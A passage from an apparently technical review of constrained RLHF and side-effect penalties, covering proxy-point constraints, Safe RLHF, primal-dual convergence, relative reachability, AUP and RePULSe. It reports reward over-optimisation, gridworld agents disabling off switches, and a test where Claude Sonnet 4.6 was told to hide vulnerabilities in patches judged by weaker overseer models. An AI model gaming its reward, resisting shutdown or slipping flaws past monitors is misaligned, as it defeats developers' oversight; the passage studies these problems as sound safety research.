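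$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(b_i - J_i(\pi))\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Take a threshold of 0.5, a step size of 1 and a multiplier that starts at 0. If the reward averages 0.3, it is 0.2 short, so the multiplier rises to 0.2 and the next policy update gives the reward that weight. If the average then reaches 0.6, the multiplier falls to 0.1. If the average stays above 0.5, the multiplier soon reaches 0, and the reward stops influencing training until it falls short again.

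The developer therefore chooses a level and lets training find the weight. However, the level applies to the policy's average. In the earlier example about a blocked drain, the dangerous answer A scored 9 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and the milder answer B scored 6 and 7. If the developer maximises helpfulness and requires an average harmlessness of 6, the best policy gives one user in four the dangerous answer and the rest answer B, which averages 6 for harmlessness and 6.75 for helpfulness. If every answer had to score at least 6 for harmlessness, the best policy would always give B.

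### Floors and caps

A floor on the harmlessness score keeps a policy from giving up too much harmlessness to gain helpfulness. This corrects a bad rule for combining two valid scores, but it doesn't correct a score that is itself inaccurate. Suppose true helpfulness peaks when the helpfulness reward reaches 2 and declines beyond that. A policy can stay above the harmlessness floor while its helpfulness reward rises to 3 and its answers become less helpful.

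A cap of 2 on the helpfulness reward would prevent this. Only a cap targets over-optimisation directly, and setting one requires the developer to know where the reward stops being useful. A floor can have a similar effect indirectly. Once the policy meets the floor, the multiplier falls, so training no longer directly pushes that score up, though the score can still rise as a side effect of raising something else.

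### Stopping each reward at its proxy point

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) believe their paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, is the first to study over-optimisation in composite rewards, which combine several simpler ones. Raising a reward beyond a certain value, which they call its proxy point, lowers true quality, so they use constraints to stop each reward there.

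They trained GPT-2 on DailyDialog, a collection of conversations between people. The model reads part of a conversation and writes the next reply. Two rewards compare its reply with the person's actual reply. METEOR measures how similar the wording is, counting synonyms as matches. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier assigns both replies to the same category, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise.

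The gold score averaged six other automatic measures, three for overlap with the human reply and three for text diversity. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these measures because optimising either reward eventually lowered the gold score, and did not intend the score to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test whether constraints prevent over-optimisation, but it can't show how common over-optimisation is.

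To find the proxy points, they first trained models on each of the two rewards alone, with no KL penalty. The gold score rose and then fell in both cases. They then fitted a surface to the gold scores from these runs, as a function of both rewards, and found that its highest point was at different reward values from the two separate peaks.

They attribute the difference to the correlation between the rewards. Training on one also changes the other, so the peak found for one depends on the value of the other during that run. For example, suppose rewards $x$ and $y$ give a gold score of $x + y - x^2 - y^2 - xy$, and training on either one raises the other half as fast. In each separate run, the gold score peaks when the trained reward reaches 0.43. Raising both rewards to 0.43 gives a gold score of 0.31, while the best gold score is 0.33, with both rewards at 0.33. The separate peaks are too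 high because each run only partly raised the other reward.

Moskovitz and colleagues compared four ways of using the proxy points, with thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent in the main experiments:

| Method | Main objective | Condition on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the squared distance from the proxy points, with fixed weights | Reach the proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | At least the proxy point |
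| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum of rewards, with a limit on KL divergence | At most the proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Exactly the proxy point |

μ-PPO sets floors, but its main objective gives the policy no reason to go beyond them. A reward can still drift upwards because of the correlation. If raising METEOR to its threshold also takes intent past 0.48, the intent multiplier falls to 0 and can't go any lower. The pull towards the starting model may bring intent back down, but the constraint won't.

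ξ-PPO solves this by allowing negative multipliers. With a threshold of 0.5 and a multiplier of 0.1, an average of 0.7 takes the multiplier to −0.1. Training now subtracts a tenth of the reward from the total, which pushes the average back towards 0.5. An equality constraint therefore works as both a floor and a cap.

All-PPO also caps the rewards but maximises them at the same time, and Moskovitz and colleagues think this conflict made its training unstable. PPO-SAT still needs fixed weights. Its pseudocode also penalises each reply by the squared distance from the target, which is a problem for the intent reward. With a target of 0.48, a reply with the wrong intent (reward 0) gets a penalty of 0.23 and one with the right intent (reward 1) gets 0.27, so the penalty slightly favours the wrong intent instead of holding the average at 0.48.

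ξ-PPO had the highest gold score at the end of training, with μ-PPO slightly behind. Both did better than All-PPO, PPO-SAT and ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. The comparison was reasonably fair, because Moskovitz and colleagues tried ten runs to choose the weights for PPO and PPO-SAT, the same number that they used to find the proxy points. The rewards behaved as the constraints required. They stayed near their thresholds with ξ-PPO and below them with All-PPO, while intent kept rising past its threshold with μ-PPO. When training lasted three times as long, ξ-PPO was also more stable than ordinary PPO.

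ξ-PPO's success could have come simply from staying close to the starting model, so the tests with other thresholds are important. Thresholds 10% higher led to over-optimisation and a lower gold score. Thresholds 10% lower gave faster progress at first but a lower final score. The joint proxy points also worked better than the separate ones. The location of the thresholds therefore mattered, at least in this experiment.

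*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had already used an adjustable weight for the KL penalty, raising it when the policy had drifted further than a target and lowering it when the drift was smaller. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that a Lagrange multiplier behaves the same way. They apply the same idea to the rewards, although they had to bound the multipliers because noisy updates made training unstable.

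### Finding the thresholds in one run

Ten training runs to find two thresholds would take a lot of compute for a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried finding them during a single run with the Nelder-Mead method, which uses only the gold scores and needs no gradients. For two rewards, the search keeps three pairs of thresholds. It trains the policy to each pair with ξ-PPO, measures the resulting gold score, and replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. If the better pairs are (0.46, 0.22) and (0.48, 0.21) and the worst is (0.43, 0.20), the next pair to try is (0.51, 0.23).

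This took 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten search runs and a final run. Moskovitz and colleagues report that it achieved strong gold scores. Some searches found the best point on the fitted surface, but at least one stopped at a lower peak. The range of achievable thresholds was small, so one of the three starting pairs may already have been good. With more rewards, the search could more easily miss the best point.

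Both ways of finding proxy points need access to the gold score. In a real system, this means paying people or trusting a stronger model to judge answers during training. A developer with that access could also stop training when the gold score starts to fall. Constraints have an advantage over early stopping because different rewards can reach their proxy points at different times. But the evidence comes from a small model with two rewards, and no person judged the answers.

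### When the proxy reward stays put but quality changes

A cap on the proxy reward protects quality only if quality stays the same while the proxy reward does. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found that quality can change even when the proxy reward does not. They used ξ-PPO as a baseline for their own method, BSPO. They trained the language model Alpaca-7B against a single learned reward model and took the gold score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. To set the threshold, they ran ordinary PPO several times, noted the proxy reward at which the gold score peaked in each run, and used the most cautious of these values.

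The constraint held the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Answer length also varied more unpredictably than with any other method tested. The researchers concluded that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when over-optimisation begins.

Many different policies have the same average proxy reward, which would explain this result. An average of 2 can come from answers that all deserve a 2, or from a mixture of good answers that score 1 and overrated ones that score 3. A constrained policy can therefore move from the first case to the second without changing its average.

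Measurements by Dai and colleagues suggest that the overrated answers come from tokens that are implausible given the reward model's training data. In one experiment, the proxy and gold models agreed on whether a new answer was better than the starting model's 75.9% of the time when every token in the new answer was plausible, but only 58.1% of the time when some were not. BSPO directly discourages implausible tokens, and it reached the highest gold reward with proxy models of all three sizes.

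Dai and colleagues used ξ-PPO as a baseline for their own competing method, and they had to change how it bounds its multipliers because their runs had fewer training steps. Their experiment used only one reward, so it did not test how ξ-PPO handles correlated proxy points, which Moskovitz and colleagues designed it to do. However, the constraint held the proxy reward near its target, so a poorly enforced cap is unlikely to explain the changes in the gold reward.

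### Safe RLHF: limiting average harm

The best-known use of constraints in RLHF is to limit harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which it calls cost. It then maximises the helpfulness reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

Labellers first marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, using the loss

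$$L_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_w) - C(y_l)) + \log\sigma(s_w C(y_w)) + \log\sigma(s_l C(y_l))\big].$$

Here $C$ is the cost of an answer to a given prompt and $y_w$ is the more harmful answer in the pair. The label $s$ is 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so a cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that the answer is harmful. Without the safety labels, the zero point would be arbitrary, as it is in an ordinary reward model.

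Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they instead required the average cost plus a margin $d$ to be at most zero. Very safe answers can then offset harmful ones, as in the drain example, although a larger margin leaves less room for this.

Safe RLHF started with Alpaca-7B and ran three rounds of training. In each round, the researchers collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran reinforcement learning again. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the data. On a set of test prompts, labellers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

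The model also became more helpful. In human comparisons, its Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent on the usual scale to beating the original model about 89% and 80% of the time. In the third round, the model was already safe enough that training mostly raised helpfulness while keeping the cost low.

The fall in harmful answers reflects the new prompts and labels as well as the constraint. Comparing the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, is a more specific test of the constraint. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still rated the results below those from the moving multiplier.

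In theory, however, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should give the same best policy if the objective includes a KL penalty. The moving multiplier may have done better because the best weight lay between the fixed weights tested, or because changing the weight during training helped the policy reach a better result.

Labelling helpfulness and safety separately also helped. Labellers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Training on the overall preferences improved helpfulness but reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF did. This fits the earlier finding that using a pooled reward model results in a trade-off that nobody chose.

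The limit is only as reliable as the cost model, which correctly classified about 86% of test answers as safe or harmful in the third round. Human safety judgements are therefore better evidence of safety than the model's costs. Dai and colleagues did not cap the helpfulness reward or compare it with a gold score during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether Safe RLHF prevents over-optimisation of helpfulness.

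*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that changed the constraint or the way of enforcing it. HC-RLHF requires safety with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of just the average. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost during generation.

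### Whether training settles on a safe policy

Changing the multipliers during training can also keep it from stabilizing. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF as more complex and unstable than ordinary RLHF because it adjusts the policy and the multiplier at the same time.

The drain example shows how this can happen. With a multiplier of $\lambda$ on harmlessness, answer A scores $9 + 3\lambda$ and answer B scores $6 + 7\lambda$, so A wins if $\lambda$ is below 0.75 and B wins if it is above. Suppose the harmlessness threshold is 6, the step size is 0.1 and the policy always gives the higher-scoring answer. At 0.7 the policy gives A, which is 3 points short on harmlessness, so the multiplier rises to 1.0. The policy then gives B three times, which brings the multiplier back to 0.7, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

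Averaged over the whole cycle, the policy gives A a quarter of the time, which is the best policy for an average harmlessness of 6. But a developer normally releases the last version of a model. If training stops at the wrong point in the cycle, that version gives the dangerous answer every time.

Standard guarantees for this kind of training have the same weakness, since they cover only the average of the policies produced during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that developers can't average the parameters of a large model, and uses a fixed penalty for excess cost instead. Rewarded soups successfully averaged the parameters of fine-tuned models, but the guarantee covers the average of the policies' behaviour, which a model with averaged parameters may not reproduce.

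Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, prove a convergence result for the final policy. Primal-dual methods update the policy (the primal variable) and the multipliers (the dual variables) together. The "optimistic" version predicts the next policy and multipliers, then uses those predictions to correct the updates. In their experiments, the multiplier's update uses twice the latest gap minus the previous gap.

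In the example at the start of this section, the reward was first 0.2 below the threshold and then 0.1 above it. The ordinary rule lowered the multiplier from 0.2 to 0.1. The optimistic rule would subtract 0.4, stopping at 0, because the reward is already rising quickly. Reacting to the direction of change damps the oscillation.

Li and colleagues compare ordinary and optimistic updates on a model with two possible answers. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, but a safety constraint allows the first at most 30% of the time. The starting model already gives the first answer 30% of the time, so the best policy is the starting model unchanged. With their KL penalty weight of 0.05, this policy is optimal only if the constraint's multiplier is exactly 1. At a multiplier of 0.9, the optimal policy would give the first answer 76% of the time, and at 1.1, only 5%. Ordinary updates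 kept oscillating, while the optimistic ones converged.

The theorem says that the distance from the best policy and multipliers shrinks by at least a constant factor with each step. It requires three assumptions:

- some policy meets every constraint with room to spare;
- all rewards are bounded; and
- the starting model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability.

This version applies to policies that can assign any probabilities to answers. For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only that training ends near the best policy. It assumes that small parameter changes cause limited changes in the answers' probabilities, and that the errors in each update are small.

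The condition on the minimum probability is demanding for a language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most about $10^{-450}$. The remaining error depends partly on this minimum, so the guarantee may be very loose in practice.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on Alpaca-7B, using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. They chose step sizes large enough to make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic method finished with better scores for both helpfulness and safety, but these scores came from the same models used in training. The experiment therefore shows more stable optimisation of the learned scores but doesn't test for over-optimisation. The theorem, like the guarantees for Pareto methods, covers only the learned scores.

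## How penalties for side effects are built

A developer can set a threshold for the average harm a policy may do, and the penalty per unit of harm is then adjusted during training to meet it. Another option is to fix the penalty per unit in advance, in which case the amount of harm depends on the outcome of training. Economists have long proposed setting a fixed price in this way for harms that fall on people outside a transaction.

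### Putting a price on harm

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone with no say in the activity that causes it. For example, a factory that dumps waste in a river saves money but harms people who fish downstream. Similarly, when a chatbot writes a convincing fake review, the user who asked for it is pleased, so the answer may earn a high helpfulness reward, but the shoppers it misleads have no part in the rating.

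The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such activities in the early twentieth century. A Pigouvian tax charges the factory for each unit of waste according to the damage it does, so the factory pollutes only when its gain exceeds the damage. An externality penalty does the same in training:

$$R(x,y) = r_{\text{task}}(x,y) - \lambda\, h(x,y),$$

where $h$ is the measured harm and $\lambda$ is the price per unit.

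Suppose plan A earns a reward of 10 and does 4 units of harm, while plan B earns 7 and does 1. A earns 3 more than B but also does 3 more units of harm, so B scores higher whenever the penalty per unit of harm is above 1. If only half of A's harm is measured, A has just 1 more unit of measured harm than B, and the penalty must be above 3 for B to score higher.

Raising the penalty weight to compensate for an inaccurate measure of side effects distorts other choices. If the right weight is 2, B should score 5. At a weight of 3.5, B correctly beats A, but it scores only 3.5 and wrongly loses to a harmless plan with a task reward of 4. Raising the weight also can't penalise harms that the measure misses entirely. A plan with a task reward of 10 and no measured harm scores 10 at any weight, and each increase widens its lead over B.

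The penalty weight can also be too high. Above 7, B scores less than zero, so doing nothing is better than either A or B. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, describes the same difficulty with penalties on an agent's impact: the agent stops acting if the weight is too large and may cause unintended damage if it is too small.

The penalty also needs to measure harm in fixed units. Normalising the harm scores within each group of answers, as GDPO does with its rewards, would change the penalty for the same harm whenever the spread of the scores changed.

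If the penalty weight is fixed, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any amount of harm. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use the same formula for a hypothetical AI with a goal such as curing cancer. They recommend a bounded task reward whose maximum the AI can easily approach. If the reward can't exceed 10 and each unit of measured harm subtracts 2, no plan with more than 5 units of measured harm can score better than doing nothing.

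### Comparing the world with a baseline

The formula needs a measure of harm, but no developer can list every way of doing damage. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) contrasts side effects with problems such as avoiding obstacles, where it is clear what counts as a failure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests penalising change to the environment in general, arguing that side effects are probably harmful on average because they disrupt a state of the world that may reflect what people want. It also suggests a limited "budget" of impact, which would be a constraint instead of a penalty.

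Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the penalty by comparing the state of the world with a baseline state:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent acts, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, $d$ measures the difference and $\beta$ is the price. They want an agent to avoid breaking a vase to save a few steps but still break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would forbid both. A penalty can outweigh the small reward for the shortcut without outweighing the large one for the omelette.

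The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a tiny simulated world of square cells, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised for departures from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it. The researchers call this interference.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. An agent penalised for departing from this baseline has no reason to stop a customer eating sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. However, the baseline fails when the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before the vase breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalised at every step while the vase is intact. It therefore collects the reward and puts the vase back on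 the belt, a failure known as offsetting.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, prevent offsetting with a stepwise inaction baseline. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing at that step, so it is penalised only once for saving the vase. This comparison can miss delayed effects, such as a vase breaking several steps after the agent puts it on a belt. Both groups therefore simulate what would happen if the agent took the action or did nothing, and then did nothing for some time.

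The penalty still depends on what inaction leads to. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in it.

### Relative reachability

The measure of difference matters as much as the baseline. One option is to penalise the agent when it can no longer return to the baseline state. This penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

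Relative reachability looks at every state the agent could have reached. The reachability $R(x;y)$ is 1 if the agent is already in state $y$, 0 if it can never get there from $x$, and somewhere in between if it can get there with time or luck. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

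$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\,0\big),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states. Suppose a world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline. Pushing a box to the side makes one of them unreachable, and pushing it into a corner makes six unreachable. The penalties are 0.1 and 0.6. If neither push can be fully undone, the simpler measure gives both a penalty of 1.

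In a gridworld with this choice, agents using relative reachability took the longer, safer route and pushed the box to the side. Agents using the simpler measure pushed it into the corner with every baseline. For each penalty and gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues picked the best of eight penalty weights, using a performance score that included the side effect. A developer who didn't know the side effects in advance couldn't tune the weight this way.

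The exact calculation is also impractical outside small worlds because it compares every pair of states. Ten objects with ten possible positions each give $10^{10}$ states and $10^{20}$ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative sample of states and giving more weight to the states people care about most.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure impact by what the agent could still achieve. They worry that a robot with a faulty reward might break expensive equipment before anyone corrects the reward. Broken equipment hinders many goals, so they expect that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will also remain able to pursue the correct one.

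Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward $i$, the value $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most of that reward the agent could collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With $\varnothing$ standing for doing nothing, the penalised reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

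Suppose doing nothing leaves three auxiliary values at 5, 3 and 2, and pushing a crate into a corner changes them to 5, 1 and 0. The changes add up to 4 and the original values to 10, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the penalty is $0.67 \times 4/10 \approx 0.27$. If the push lowers only the last value, to 1.5, the penalty is about 0.03.

AUP penalises increases as well as decreases in what an agent can achieve, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. An agent about to be switched off can expect no further reward, so disabling the switch increases what it can achieve. A penalty on decreases alone would not apply. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising increases can also discourage desirable changes.

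Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds. An agent passed if it did as well as possible without trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, offsetting or interfering:

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Offsetting | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
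| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses the stepwise baseline and penalises increases. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for preferring AUP to relative reachability.

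The penalised agents in the table could predict the results of their actions perfectly. A version of AUP without a model of the world compared only the immediate effects of each action, and it failed the off-switch test. In a simple case with one auxiliary reward for staying on, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1, whereas a comparison with an actual shutdown would make it 250.

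With $\lambda$ above 1, the penalty also kept the agent from ever completing the task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the agent incurred the full penalty of $\lambda$ for a reward of 1.

### SafeLife

These gridworlds had only dozens of states. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced a harder test and wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. The rewards do not account for fragile green patterns, so a separate score measures how much the agent has disturbed them.

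*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted AUP to this test. An agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. That number became the only auxiliary reward, and the agent was never told that green cells mattered. The agent then spent another million steps learning how much of this reward it could get from each situation before training on the penalised task reward.

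The results after training, compared with the same algorithm (PPO) without a penalty, were:

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

AUP therefore reduced harm that was not specified in either the task reward or the penalty, sometimes without reducing task performance. The size of the effect is uncertain. In a second set of runs on the first task, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward with just over half the side effects. The researchers also tested the agents in their training environments.

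A simpler method penalised the agent for every cell that had changed from its starting state. It matched or beat AUP at avoiding side effects in the three tasks without random new cells, but earned less reward. In the fourth task, where new cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned no reward.

Raising AUP's final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher weights stopped it from moving. Using more than two auxiliary rewards worked poorly, although about five had been necessary in one of the earlier gridworlds. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern reduces what the agent could achieve under many different rewards, which would explain why one auxiliary reward was enough. They do not know why adding more worsened the results.

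### Low impact as a separate objective

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert describe low-impact reinforcement learning as having two objectives: achieve a goal, and affect everything unrelated to it as little as possible. A developer can therefore keep impact as a separate component of a reward vector instead of subtracting it from the task reward. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach and tests several nonlinear ways of combining the task reward with the impact component.

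One such rule, thresholded lexicographic ordering, gives low harm strict priority over the task reward but treats all harm up to a threshold as equal. With a threshold of 2, plan B (reward 7, harm 1) beats plan A (reward 10, harm 4). A plan with reward 9 and harm 2 also beats A, and it beats B because the two tie on harm and its reward is higher.

The threshold differs most from a weighted penalty when the rewards are large. If A earned 100 instead of 10, it would beat B by 92 to 5 with a penalty weight of 2, but it would still lose under the threshold. The developer has to choose an acceptable level of harm instead of a penalty weight, and no reward can make up for exceeding that level. Any harm that isn't measured still counts as zero.

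Vamplew and colleagues use a potential-based impact measure. Such measures generally give each state a number and penalise the agent by the change in that number at each step. For example, moving a box away might add a penalty of 1 and moving it back would subtract 1, so temporary changes add no net penalty if there is no discounting.

They found that thresholded rules could balance the two objectives, but agents sometimes stopped taking useful actions during learning. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe earlier lexicographic methods as heuristics without guarantees and note that some could fail to reach the goal. The Bellman equation, which ordinary reinforcement learning uses to calculate an action's value from the value of the next state, doesn't apply to these methods.

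### Penalties on language models' answers

In language-model training, a developer can penalise specific faults in an answer. The simplest penalty is on length. A penalty of 0.002 per token lowers the reward by 0.2 for every 100 tokens, whether they are padding or useful detail. Length can be measured exactly, but it is only a proxy for wasting the reader's time. ODIN avoids setting a penalty rate by separating length from quality in the reward model.

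Repetition is closer to being a fault in itself. Kim and Seo multiplied their reward by a repetition score, so a score of 0.75 lowers a reward of 10 by 2.5 and a reward of 2 by 0.5. A subtracted penalty lowers both by the same amount, so a high reward for other qualities can offset it.

Wang and colleagues explain that policies pick up such habits because padding, formatting and politeness can all raise the score and are easier to produce than better reasoning. With a penalty on length, a policy gains less from padding, but formatting and politeness are as easy to produce as before.

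Penalties for harmful content usually rely on another model to measure the harm. Safe RLHF uses a cost model for this, with a learned multiplier that adjusts the penalty's weight during training. Such a model can miss harm, and the algorithm can only penalise answers that are sampled in training. If one answer in a million is harmful, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 harmful answers, but a training run that samples 80,000 answers has only about an 8% chance of sampling even one.

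Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe. It trains a second language model to find the first model's bad answers. The second model aims at the distribution

$$\sigma(y\mid x) \propto p(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $p$ is the model in training and $\beta$ controls how strongly the search favours low rewards. For example, suppose a model gives a good answer with a reward of 5 in 99.9% of cases and a bad one with a reward of −5 in the rest. With $\beta = 1$, the bad answer has a probability of about 96% under $\sigma$.

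RePULSe then adds a term to the usual training loss:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\log p(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term raises the average reward, and the second lowers the probability of the bad answers that the search finds. Updates treat $\sigma$ as fixed, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. The second model trains throughout because the first model's remaining bad answers change as that model improves.

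In a small demonstration, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2 to complete "This man is a" with up to two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. Such short completions made it possible to calculate the exact probability of producing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that probability quickly at first, then only slightly. RePULSe lowered it much further, with almost the same average reward.

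They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, so it made half as many updates as the other methods to keep the comparison fair. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward (after a KL penalty) and bad answers, although with the smaller model only when bad answers were already rare. In a test with ten prompts, it also seemed to resist an automated jailbreaking attack better.

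In these larger tests, an answer counted as bad if the training reward model scored it below a threshold. Zhao and colleagues chose the thresholds by reading examples, and most answers below them were egregiously bad. But the tests can't detect harm that the reward model overlooks. Neither can RePULSe's search, which makes better use of the existing reward model but adds no new measure of harm.

The results also depended on strong KL penalties, which quickly brought training close to convergence. With weaker penalties, the other methods did far better than RePULSe when given twice as many updates. RePULSe also produces a second model trained to write harmful answers, which could be dangerous if it were large and someone leaked it.

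### Impact measures for language models

Most experiments on impact measures have used gridworlds and games, and few have used language models. One difficulty is defining inaction for a chatbot. It could mean an empty answer or a refusal, but any useful answer departs from both. The training system also doesn't simulate the effects that matter, which happen outside the conversation, for instance when someone follows advice about mixing cleaning products.

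*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation (AUP) to language-model agents, applying the penalty when the agent chooses an action, not during training. Other models, called overseers, score each possible action and a cautious baseline action. The penalty for an action is the absolute difference between its score and the baseline's, summed over the overseers. A controller raises the penalty's weight after a harmful action and lowers it after a safe one, aiming for a chosen rate of harm.

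They tested this on 300 software bugs. For each bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and half the time the researchers told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as overseers, and the least thorough patch was the baseline:

| Choice of patch | Hidden vulnerability | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
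| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The controller kept the rate of harm at or below these targets, but the overseers' scores contributed little. Choosing the most thorough patch in a random 9% of cases, and the baseline in the rest, would give about the same 5% rate of vulnerabilities and fix 13.5% of the bugs. Raising that share to 38% would match the 21% rate and fix 18.5% of the bugs.

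The penalty had a larger effect in a text adventure game with ethical choices. With a target of 10%, it cut avoidable violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. Random mixing with the same rate of violations would have earned about 44.6. In both tests, the controller received feedback after every action on whether that action had caused harm, which developers often can't get so quickly. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling a long-run average is less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

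## What models do when trained against a penalty

When a model keeps causing harm despite a penalty, the developer can make the penalty larger or apply it more often. In the experiments so far, larger penalties have often changed little, and in one case they seem to have led the model to give safe but useless answers. More frequent penalties have helped more, as long as the trigger could detect the harm.

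### Multiplying the penalty

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, varied penalties from zero to 20 times their normal size. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems in which a model scores points for the outcomes of its plans. The 32 "historical" systems reconstruct real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Nobody tells the model to look for loopholes, so the benchmark tests whether training for points leads it to find them anyway.

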